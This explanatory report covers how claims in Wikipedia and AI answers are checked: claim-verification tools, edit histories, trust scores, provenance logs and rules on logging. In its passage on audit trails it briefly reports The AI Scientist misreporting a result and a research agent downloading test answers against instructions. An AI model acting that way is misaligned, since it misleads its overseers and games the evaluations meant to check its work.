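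Flagged Revisions seems to have driven away fewer newcomers than its critics expected. Tran and colleagues estimated that about 67% of newcomers with an account whose first edits were never published came back within 60 days, and that the system reduced this rate by about 2%. Hungarian administrators switched the system off for a time in 2017 to see whether more newcomers would stay, and noticed no difference. Whether newcomers' first edits were published mattered much more. Before Flagged Revisions, newcomers with an account had about 3.6 times the odds of returning if their first edits were published, though people who write acceptable edits may also be keener to continue.

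Requiring an account is a stricter barrier, and research discussed by Tran and colleagues found that it reduced good contributions as well as bad ones. The loss can be considerable. A 2009 study in Mindel and colleagues' review found that many of Wikipedia's high-quality contributions come from unregistered people who edit only once. The person who owns a copy of Marsh's book and could correct the lighthouse date may be one of these one-time editors.

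## Automatic checking of model claims

ClueBot NG can't tell whether the keeper at Harrow Point first lit the electric lamp in 1911 or 1913, because it never looks for evidence about the lighthouse. Developers have built other programs that do look for evidence, mainly to check what language models write. Most of them follow five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Pick out the claims that need checking.
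3. Search for evidence on each one.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. Delete, rewrite or flag the claims that fail.

In 2023, FActScore popularized splitting a text into atomic claims and judging each one, according to *MedScore* (2025), a paper on checking medical answers. FActScore, which is also the source of the biography questions in OpenAI's tests, compares each claim in a biography with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) searches Google instead and judges each claim from the short snippets in the results.

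FActScore and SAFE score a text without changing it. RARR (2023) searches for evidence on what a model has written and rewrites the parts that the evidence contradicts. WikiChat (2023), a chatbot from Stanford, drafts an answer, keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports, and combines them with facts from its own search before the user sees anything. Newer systems often give each step to a separate model. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which one model plans what to look for and another changes the plan as evidence comes in.

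### Splitting the answer and choosing claims

Suppose a model writes that the keeper first lit the lamp in 1913 and that wrecks then fell by half. A checker that treats this as one claim may pass it because Marsh confirms the date. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that some of its own system's mistakes occurred this way, with the checker accepting an unsplit compound claim on partial evidence.

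Splitting exposes the claim about wrecks, but it can also introduce errors. *MedScore* lists several that occur when software splits medical answers. The software may drop a condition, so that advice for some patients becomes advice for everyone. It may leave a pronoun like "it" unexplained, so that nobody can look up the claim, or add a claim that wasn't in the answer. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can make the final verdict wrong even if every later judgement is right.

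Estimates of how often this happens vary. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on checking veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 passages. Eleven had problems, most of them minor, and correcting them barely altered the scores. The review found no missing facts, whereas Xu and colleagues' splitting step missed about 17% of the facts in Google's overviews. A missing fact is the worst failure at this stage because the later steps can't check it.

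Splitting a sentence into atomic claims also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true atomic claims, independently of one another, and a sentence passes only if all its parts do. A true sentence with five parts will fail 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). This may be one reason earlier studies, summarised in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), found no consistent benefit from splitting. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Otherwise it could make no difference or make verification worse.

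The checker then has to select which claims to check. Many tools check only sentences with a citation, so a model could avoid the check by leaving the citation out. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, sorts claims into six types and checks three. These are claims with their own citation and two types of uncited claim that rely on support elsewhere in the report, which the software tries to trace. The software skips the other three types, which include statements about the report's own structure.

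### Finding and judging the evidence

A search snippet may be enough to check a birth date, but the evidence for a claim in a research report can be spread across a whole paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepFact-Eval, a checker for such claims. The checker reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises each one. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if there is still not enough evidence.

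The team tested it against other checkers on 621 claims from 15 research reports. All the systems in this table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it passed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
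| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

Roughly 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that passed every claim would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE often rejected a claim because its search had failed. Deleting the claims it rejected from these reports would have removed 59% of the supported ones. By contrast, GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team adapted for checking, accepted sources as support when they were only on the same topic as the claim.

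DeepFact-Eval's lead over the others is large, but the labels may be biased towards it. Experts first labelled the claims alone, then revised their labels over three rounds after reading the verdicts and reasoning of automatic checkers. Two of the three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so any mistake that persuaded the experts now counts as a correct answer. On two older datasets with independent labels, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 84.6% and 82.0%. Huang and colleagues re-examined the cases where it disagreed with the labels and raised these figures to 94.7% and 93.0%. They did not re-examine the cases where it agreed in the same way, so the correction could only raise the figures.

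Cost limits its use too. Checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $232, or $42 in groups of ten.

The same study shows why agreement with people is an imperfect test of a checker. Experts with doctoral-level training, working alone on reports in their own fields, correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. About four fifths of these claims contained planted errors, so the figure mostly reflects how often the experts noticed them. After the three rounds of reviewing the checkers' evidence, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. They had corrected a mistake because of a correct checker on 22.4% of the claims, and abandoned a right answer because of a wrong one on 2.8%.

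A program can be given the right evidence and still misjudge it. In *Trust but Verify*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested four older entailment models on claims paired with evidence that people had already selected. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or was insufficient, and they were right 36% to 42% of the time, little better than guessing.

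A current language model does better at checking legal answers. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model drafts an answer and a separate critic compares each claim with the passage it cites. Two annotators with legal training judged a sample of the claims. They agreed with 80% of the critic's flags, and the critic had caught 88% of the claims they considered poorly supported. The sample contained equal numbers of the critic's four verdicts, only one of which is a pass. If the critic normally passes most claims, the sample included too few of the poorly supported claims it passed, and the 88% figure is too high.

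The critic was much worse at identifying what was wrong, and its exact verdict matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time. Claims about what a document leaves out are a particular problem. One answer included the claim that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property, and the critic marked it as unsupported because the cited clause was about revenue sharing. The claim may well be true, but a contract seldom has a clause that can be cited to show an omission.

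Some errors arise when a model combines evidence from many tools, rather than in any single claim. Eswaran and colleagues identified seven types of these errors in cryptocurrency analysis that factual checks do not reliably catch. Errors may also be harder to find when the model that wrote the claims is more capable. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models more often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which checkers reject more easily.

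### How often a flag is right

A checker's usefulness also depends on what share of claims are fabricated. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fabricated. A checker catches 90% of the fabricated claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound ones. Of its 140 flags, 45 are correct and 95 are false, so only 32% are right. It passes the other 860 claims, including 5 fabrications.

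The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of claims that are fabricated, d is the share of fabricated claims the checker catches, and f is the share of sound claims it wrongly flags. The table keeps d at 90% and f at 10%.

| Fabricated claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Fabrications among passed claims |
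|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 of 740 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 of 860 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 of 892 |

As models fabricate less, a larger share of the flags will be false even if the checker stays just as good.

A checker can have high overall accuracy even when most of the claims it rejects are sound. If 50 of 1,000 claims are fabricated, a checker that catches 45 of them but also rejects 95 sound claims gives the right verdict on 900, while a program that passed everything would be right on 950. By the standard in *The Future of Facts* (2026), if 10% of the statements are wrong, a useful checker has to be more than 90% accurate. This standard treats rejecting a sound claim as just as bad as passing a fabrication. A medical publisher might accept losing 95 sound claims to remove 45 fabrications, but someone writing a travel guide might not.

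Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured these rates in *HALLMARK* for programs that look for invented or inaccurate references. Most of the bad references in their test were altered versions of real ones. The last column assumes that 2% of references are bad, which they consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Sound references flagged | Flags that would be right |
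|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

The first three worked from their parameters alone. Letting a model look up references made false alarms worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 3.4 times as many sound references with the lookup tool as without it. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although no database covers every paper.

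The two-stage system in the last row avoids this by sending a model only the references that a simpler program can't settle. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test's categories of error, so they treat its result as an upper bound. Even at that upper bound, about two thirds of the flags would be false. Each flag is an accusation against a named author, and the researchers recommend that a person review every one.

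### What checking does to the final text

A checker that agrees well with people does not necessarily improve the answers, because the developer still has to act on its flags, and each way of doing so has a drawback. In the worked example, deleting every flagged claim would cut the fabricated share from 5% to 0.6%, but would also remove a tenth of the sound claims. Having a person review the flags would save those claims but require 140 checks. Having a model rewrite the flagged claims could in principle keep the sound ones without human review, if the model rewrites them correctly.

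*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a typical procedure for checking finished research reports. An agent picks the claims that matter most to the conclusions and searches for evidence on each. It leaves supported claims alone, corrects those that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest. Because revision can damage a text, RARR's evaluation measured how much of the original survived as well as how well evidence supported the new version.

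Qian and colleagues tested GANDR on 185 questions, counting an answer as correct if it reached the right legal conclusion and every citation led to a passage the system had retrieved. GANDR scored 70.8%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative, but the claim checks did not produce this gain. The system accepts any first draft in the right format, regardless of the critic's result, and it accepted the first draft in 98.6% of runs. In the other runs, rewriting never produced a draft that passed.

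In another version, the system accepted a draft only if at least 95% of its claims passed the critic's check. The critic sent back almost every draft, the rewrites got worse, and accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. An off-the-shelf system in which a model corrected its own draft scored 21.6%, compared with 38.4% for a single prompt. Most of that gap came from citations that did not lead to a source.

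These results are a warning about automatic rewriting, but they don't settle whether it reduces fabricated claims. The accuracy measure tests whether a citation leads to a retrieved passage, not whether the passage supports the claim, so removing an unsupported claim would not have improved a rewrite's score. GANDR does give a lawyer the critic's verdict on every claim, at 3.0 to 3.3 times the cost of the best alternative.

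Automatic checking has worked better where software can give a definite answer. For example, Rao and colleagues' link-testing program helped GPT-5.1 remove nearly all its dead links. Rewriting prose is harder, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) concludes that research agents are unreliable when they revise a report over several turns. Any new sentence they add also needs checking.

### Checkers that repeat the writer's errors

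An easy way to check an answer is to ask the model that wrote it whether it is correct. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open-weight models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, and on average the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

This was partly because the models were lenient towards all answers, whichever model wrote them. To separate this leniency from a bias towards their own mistakes, the team had all six models judge wrong answers from every model, without telling them which model had written each one. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds that it accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

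When a model answered the question again without seeing its original answer, it still repeated the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Over five rounds of checking and correction, the models fixed only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

A narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then check the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that had the model simply answer again. For the lighthouse, the equivalent would be to ask what year page 88 gives for the first lighting, rather than whether 1911 is correct. The experiment covered only images, so the gain may not carry over to text.

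Checking with a different model should help if the two models make different mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

That is a sizeable improvement, but it may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheaper model from Google was no better than Claude at finding errors. Different developers' models can also share mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate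 models were more alike.

In the worked example, a second, equally accurate checker could review the 140 flags, with a claim staying flagged only if both checkers reject it. If the second checker's errors are independent of the first's, about 50 flags remain and 81% of them are right, but the number of fabrications that get through rises from 5 to between 9 and 10. If it makes exactly the same errors, the second check changes nothing and all 140 flags remain.

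*VStress* (2026) simulated the cases in between. A single check had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on good and bad items) of 66.1%. A majority vote of five checks raised this by 11.0 points when their errors were independent, but by only 5.1 points when they partly shared a cause in the prompt. When the errors strongly reinforced one another, the vote was 1.3 points worse than a single check.

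Two different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same pages. The agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* looks for evidence in the same search environment that the report's author used. If the hotel's ten web pages led the writer to give the date as 1911, a checker with the same search tool will probably find those pages again and accept the date. Giving the checker Marsh's book would help more than changing the model.

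### Tools for Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's editors can use an automatic checker to decide where to look, then make corrections themselves. CLAIRE, which Semnani and colleagues used to estimate contradictions in Wikipedia, takes an atomic claim, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting information, and uses what it finds to guide its next search. It also gathers background to distinguish people with similar names, and it explains technical terms. A browser extension highlights suspicious claims and links to the conflicting passages.

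Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so an editor working through ordinary articles would find fewer and see more false alarms. In the random sample used to estimate contradictions, about half of CLAIRE's flags were correct.

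CLAIRE compares Wikipedia's claims with the rest of Wikipedia. In 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing whether a model could compare them with their cited sources instead, as described in *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker. A staff member started with 300 edits from December 2025 that had apparently added a citation to English Wikipedia. Eight of the edits had since disappeared. Of the other 292, only 251 yielded both a claim and a web address, and the software could load 192 of the pages. Some of those were paywalled or had text the software couldn't extract. In all, almost half of the citations couldn't be checked automatically, including any to a printed book like Marsh's.

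The staff member then read the sources for 51 claims by people with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The rest were in other languages or would not open. This is a small sample of beginners' work, and the staff member expected the failure rate across Wikipedia to be much lower. The failure rate affects who should see the flags, because it changes the share of flags that are right. In the worked example, 75% of the checker's flags would be right if a quarter of claims lacked support, but only 32% would be right if 5% did.

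Deciding what counts as support was also difficult. The claims averaged 4.5 parts, but editors often accept a source that covers the main point. In a trial on 37 claims, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters recognised unsupported claims well but was too strict with supported ones. For instance, it flagged that a source did not mention that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. Sentences with several footnotes are similarly hard to check, because each source may cover a different part. A volunteer who built one of the existing checkers wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* that such tools could not handle these sentences.

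The Foundation has not yet released a checker of this kind. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Source Verification as an experimental suggestion* proposes showing possible failures to English Wikipedia editors with at least 250 edits, who would check the source themselves. In August 2026 a developer demonstrated the interface with placeholder data (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Build PoC for integrating LLM-generated Source Verification suggestions into Suggestion Mode*). Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider the reference popup as an entry point* proposes letting any reader request a check from the box that appears over a footnote.

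## Edit histories and provenance logs

A checker can show an editor that page 88 of Marsh's book doesn't support the 1911 date for the fictional Harrow Point lamp. But the editor needs the article's history to find out who added that date and what else the same person changed.

### What a page history records

According to Wikipedia's *Help:Page history*, a page history contains the full text of every version, the time of each edit, the editor's username or IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection), and any comment the editor left to explain the change.

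Suppose someone changed 1913 to 1911 last March with the comment "fixed typo". An editor who finds that revision can check the account's other edits. Restoring the earlier text usually takes less effort than writing the bad text did. Anthony, Smith and Williamson (2009), in *Reputation and Reliability in Collective Goods*, describe this ease of repair as one of the features that limit the damage from bad contributions. An old error takes a little more work, because restoring last February's version would also remove every good edit made since.

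It is hard to find the revision that first added a passage when an article has thousands of revisions. If a vandal deletes a paragraph and someone else restores it, a program that compares only neighbouring versions will credit the whole paragraph to the restorer. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) avoided this by comparing each version with all earlier ones. It traced 13.5 billion words and symbols in English Wikipedia to the revisions that first added them. In an earlier test, the same method credited 95% of the text to the right revision.

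Researchers can also use the history to measure how long errors last. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) uses it to determine when each citation first pointed to a retracted paper and when a bot first flagged the problem.

### Estimating trust from surviving text

Text survival is one of the two most common types of measure in research on article quality, according to the literature review *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023). The reasoning is that an editor who works on an article and leaves a sentence alone has implicitly accepted that sentence.

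Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, applied this idea to authors. An author's reputation rises when later authors keep their work and falls when later authors quickly undo it. In the French edition, other people soon undid 23.9% of the edits by registered authors with low reputations, compared with 5.7% of edits by all registered authors. (The measure weights edits by the number of words they change.)

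Low-reputation editors with accounts made only 32.2% of these short-lived edits. The figure rose to 82.9% when the researchers included unregistered editors, all of whom had the same low reputation. Much of the system's success at finding bad edits therefore came from identifying editors without accounts, which the edit history already showed.

The next version, later called WikiTrust, scored individual words. In *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008), a new word starts with a trust score based on its author's reputation. The score rises when other people edit the article and leave the word in place, especially if they edit nearby. Nobody can raise a word's score above their own reputation, and the system limits repeated increases by the same person. Readers see low-trust words on an orange background. If a newcomer changed 1913 to 1911, the new date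 would stand out in an otherwise white paragraph.

Adler and colleagues tested the scores on 1,000 articles. Words in the bottom half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of the text that editors deleted in the next revision. These words each had a 33% chance of being deleted in the next revision, compared with 1.9% for text in general.

These are good predictions of deletion, but the researchers deliberately did not test whether trusted text was true, which they considered poorly defined and laborious to judge. A false date gains trust every time an established editor fixes the grammar around it without checking Marsh's book. The test also covered only articles with at least 200 revisions. The false Seigenthaler biography had very few, and an unregistered editor wrote it, so WikiTrust would probably have coloured it orange for its whole four months, but it is unclear whether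 that would have led anyone to check it.

A single low score for unregistered editors also misses how much they vary. Anthony and colleagues measured how much of each person's text survived for 7,058 contributors to the French and Dutch Wikipedias. Unregistered people who had edited only once had the highest survival rate. This may be partly because many of them corrected spelling or grammar, which nobody has reason to change again.

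Editors may remove a source because it is unreliable or because the article is unstable. Tabibian, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling Information Reliability and Source Trustworthiness from Digital Traces*, tried to separate these causes using data on about 10 million source links added to Wikipedia articles. Their model predicted whether editors would remove a link within a given time, with a score above 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The identity of the source mattered most for quick removals, and the instability of the article for later ones. In music articles, the model estimated a 15% chance that a link to *The Guardian* would be removed within six months because of the source alone, compared with 56% for Twitter.

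The model treats every removal as a rejection of the statement. But only a quarter of the links in the test data lasted more than six months, which suggests that many disappeared in rewrites or vandalism unrelated to their reliability.

Edit histories can also help predict which articles will lose a quality award. In *A Test of Time* (2024), a model using edit-history features scored 0.80 and 0.78 on the same scale for two sets of articles. Some articles that the model wrongly predicted would lose their status had faced more reviews than those it predicted would keep theirs, so its false positives were often pages that editors had doubts about.

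### How much the history itself helps

None of these figures measures how much less reliable Wikipedia would be without its edit history. Researchers can't easily remove the history to find out, because patrollers, bots and ordinary editors all need old versions to undo damage. When ClueBot NG broke down, the history was still available, so people could revert the vandalism the bot had missed. The closest experiments change one part of the record or how readers see it.

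*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) examines the part of an edit history that identifies the editor. It covers 136 wikis on Wikia, a commercial host, that suddenly began to require an account for editing. The wikis had page histories both before and after the change. In a typical wiki, the number of edits that others reverted fell from 44 to 10 a week, and the number that others kept fell from 617 to 409. For every bad edit the rule prevented, the wiki lost about six good ones. The fall in bad edits is evidence that requiring accounts deters vandals, but the study can't separate the effect of having a name in the record from the nuisance of logging in.

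Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008), in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, tested how a summary of an article's edit history affects readers' trust. They showed people the same eight articles with invented editing statistics. One version showed recently stable text and an established editor, and the other showed recent upheaval and an unregistered editor. Readers trusted an article more with the reassuring statistics, and less with the worrying ones, than with no statistics, whether the article was good or poor.

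The experiment shows that readers respond to an edit history when someone shows it to them. It doesn't show that they become better at spotting errors, and a misleading summary evidently influenced them. Pirolli, Wollny and Suh (2009), in *So you know you're getting the best possible information*, found that a tool for exploring edit histories raised readers' opinion of Wikipedia's credibility, which is a benefit only if the articles deserved it.

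### Records an AI system could keep

Wikipedia's history records how a text changed. It doesn't record how an editor came to write a sentence, such as which pages they read or rejected. An AI system could keep both records, and a further one about where a file came from:

- A **provenance log** covers the production of an answer: the searches, the pages opened, the model version and the calls to other software.
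- A **change history** covers what happened to the text after publication, as on Wikipedia.
- An **origin record** identifies the person, company or program that made a file.

Content credentials are one form of origin record. A camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a digitally signed description of how it made or altered the file. Software can check who signed the description and whether anyone has changed the file since. The credentials can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a site that strips them. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An AI tool can watermark text by choosing certain words slightly more often, which a detector can later recognise, though heavy rewriting can erase the pattern.

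An origin record doesn't show whether the content is true. If the hotel near Harrow Point signed its web page, the signature would prove only that the hotel had published the 1911 date. A watermark in a model's answer would be the same whether the answer gave 1911 or 1913. Knowing the origin can help a reader decide how much to trust a text, but checking the date still requires a source.

### A log entry for one sentence

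Suppose a research agent writes, "The keeper at Harrow Point first lit the electric lamp in 1913." It found the date in a local newspaper's online archive. An invented log entry for that sentence might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Sentence 4 of the answer |
| Search | "Harrow Point lighthouse electric lamp first lit" |
| Pages opened | The newspaper archive, at 14:02 on 3 November 2026; the hotel's page, at 14:03 |
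| Passage | "The keeper lit the new electric lamp on Tuesday evening", issue of 9 May 1913 |
| Relation to the claim | The newspaper supports it; the hotel's page contradicts it, with 1911 |
| Stored copy | File 0412, the text of the newspaper page |
| Hash of the copy | 9f2c…e41b |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Later changes | None |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can in practice make a second file with the same hash.

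An auditor first calculates the hash of file 0412. If it matches the hash in the log, the file is the one the system saved on 3 November. The auditor then compares the sentence with the passage in the file. To see whether the page has changed since it was saved, the auditor extracts the live page's text in the same way and calculates its hash. If the two hashes differ, comparing the texts shows where the page changed. The hashes cover only the article's text because advertisements would otherwise change them on almost every visit.

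A developer who controls both the copy and the log could replace both. Depositing the hash with an outside party on the day of the answer prevents this without requiring the developer to hand over the page.

The entry lets an auditor confirm that the system opened the page and that the page supports the date. It doesn't prove that the model took the date from the page. Showing that requires tests such as changing the date on the page and asking the model again. The newspaper may also have reported the wrong date.

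### Dead links and stored copies

Without a stored copy, the auditor depends on the cited page staying online. Fetahu, Markert and colleagues (2016), in *Finding News Citations for Wikipedia*, tried to download the articles behind 1.88 million news citations in the English edition of July 2015. Their software couldn't retrieve 19% of them. Other links led to pages with hardly any text, often an index page instead of the article. In total, 26% of the citations were unusable for one of these two reasons.

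Both figures are more than ten years old. They combine links of all ages, so they don't show how quickly links stop working. They may also leave out pages that still load but with different text, like the weather pages in Xu and colleagues' study, because these would have counted as available.

Wikipedia's main remedy is to link to saved copies in public archives such as the Wayback Machine. A program called InternetArchiveBot looks for dead links in footnotes and adds archived versions where it can find them. But the archive may have saved the page months before or after the editor read it, or never saved it. An AI system can avoid this by saving each page when it reads it, although copyright may prevent the developer from showing the whole copy to the public.

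### Audit trails in research agents

Many research agents already keep logs of their actions. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that these logs are not enough because they don't link each claim to its evidence. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It reported that a method made training more efficient, although the method had used 23% more computation and taken 18% longer. The logs recorded what had run, but independent evaluators needed hours to work out how the system had reached its conclusion.

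Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each source has an address, an excerpt and a timestamp, and its links show whether it supports or contradicts a claim. They also propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit. The last column applies the measures to an invented report with ten claims.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
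|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims | 8 of 10, 80% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations | 9 of 12, 75% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all such conflicts | 1 of 2, 50% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 3, 4 and 8 minutes, average 5 |

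Contradiction transparency catches omitted conflicts that ordinary citation scores miss. An answer that gives 1913, cites the newspaper and leaves out the hotel's rival date could still have perfect coverage and soundness. But someone has to find all the conflicts before this measure can be calculated. The reasoning steps are a weaker part of the proposal. If the model writes them itself, it may make them up after reaching its answer, as with the citations that Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalized. The proposal also includes no test of whether people audit faster with such a graph.

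In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a small test with people. Their research agent saves every search, analysis and version of its code in a structured record, which an AI auditor can search and answer questions about. The team had the agent's work written up as a paper, planted false statements in it, and gave eight people an hour each to find errors. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the record and the AI auditor.

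The group with the log and the auditor reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The other group reported 21, one of which matched. On average, each person in the first group found 3.5 different planted errors, compared with 0.25 in the second. The difference is large even for such small groups, but it doesn't show the effect of the log alone, because nobody had the log without the auditor. Some of the problems that matched no planted error may also have been real mistakes.

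A second experiment isolates the log's effect better, although the reviewer was a model. Queen and colleagues took 50 of the agent's claims, falsified 25 of them and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the log and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the log the model must have missed most of the false claims.

The organisation of the log also mattered. The same model did worse with two other agents' records, even when they contained the evidence. One report had inflated a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught it, because the summary pointed to another file for the true number instead of stating it. Another report had dropped a warning about reusing test data, and all three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

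Both tests favour the log, because the planted errors were statements that contradicted it. If an agent had carried out a bad analysis and reported it accurately, the log would have matched the report. But the team also used the log to find a real problem. The agent had downloaded the answers to a test, against instructions, and the auditor traced this to a particular round of work. The researchers blocked the download and restarted from the state at the end of round five, much as an editor reverts an article to its last good version.

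### Legal duties to log and to mark

The European Union's AI Act includes duties of both kinds. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must automatically record events while they run. The companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with the later date for AI built into regulated products.

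The Act's marking duty covers far more systems. Providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

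Neither duty would give a reader the log entry for the lighthouse. A general chatbot that answers questions about history is usually not a high-risk system, so the logging rules usually wouldn't cover it. Those rules are also mainly meant to help companies and regulators trace malfunctions, so they don't give the public access to the logs. A mark identifies the text as artificial but doesn't link its claims to evidence.

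### Privacy, storage and missing entries

A public edit history can compromise editors' privacy. For years, Wikipedia's histories showed the IP address of anyone who edited without an account, which can reveal a rough location or an employer. English Wikipedia now shows a temporary account name instead, and only certain trusted users can see the IP address. An AI log is more sensitive, because a question about symptoms or debts may reveal a lot about the person asking. A developer could publish the claim, the source and the passage while keeping the question private. It would need to keep the search terms private too, since the model may have copied personal details into them.

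Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. Flöck and colleagues' record of every word in English Wikipedia up to October 2016, including deleted words, takes up 763 gigabytes, or 69 when compressed. Producing it took 25 days on one server. A popular chatbot writes far more than Wikipedia's editors do, and copies of web pages would add to the total. But many answers rely on the same pages, so a system could store each version of a page once and refer to it by its hash in every log entry.

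Missing entries are harder to deal with. According to Mozilla's *Help:Page history*, a copy of an old Wikipedia help text, some of Wikipedia's earliest history no longer exists, and when administrators delete a page, everyone else can see only a note of the deletion. Administrators sometimes have good reason to hide a record, as with the false versions of the Seigenthaler biography, but outsiders then can't check what happened.

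An AI developer could make deleted or altered log entries detectable by including in each entry the hash of the one before it, provided that an outside party holds the latest hash. The hashes can't reveal a search that was never logged, so the software that runs the searches should write the log. A model that presents unchecked work as finished could also log searches it never made.

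## Who checks the sources and corrects the errors

Footnotes and logs let people check a claim, but someone still has to do it, and most readers of Wikipedia and AI answers don't.

### How often readers open a source

Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged readers' clicks on English Wikipedia for four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked on a cited source in 0.29% of page views, or about one in 300. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Readers more often held the cursor over a footnote number to see the reference, doing so in 1.4% of views. Of the 24 million web addresses that articles cited, 93% received no clicks.

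Many of these clicks probably came from readers looking for information the article left out, rather than checking a claim. Readers clicked on sources about two and a half times as often in short articles as in comparable long ones (0.68% against 0.27%), and an article's click rate tended to fall as the article grew. References about births, deaths and relationships were especially popular. The figures exclude the people most likely to check a source, because the team removed anyone who logged in or edited during the study.

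People rarely click the sources in Google's AI Overviews either. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. In about 1% of visits to a results page with an overview, the next page the person opened was one of the overview's sources. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers recorded only the first three sources. They also collected the overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

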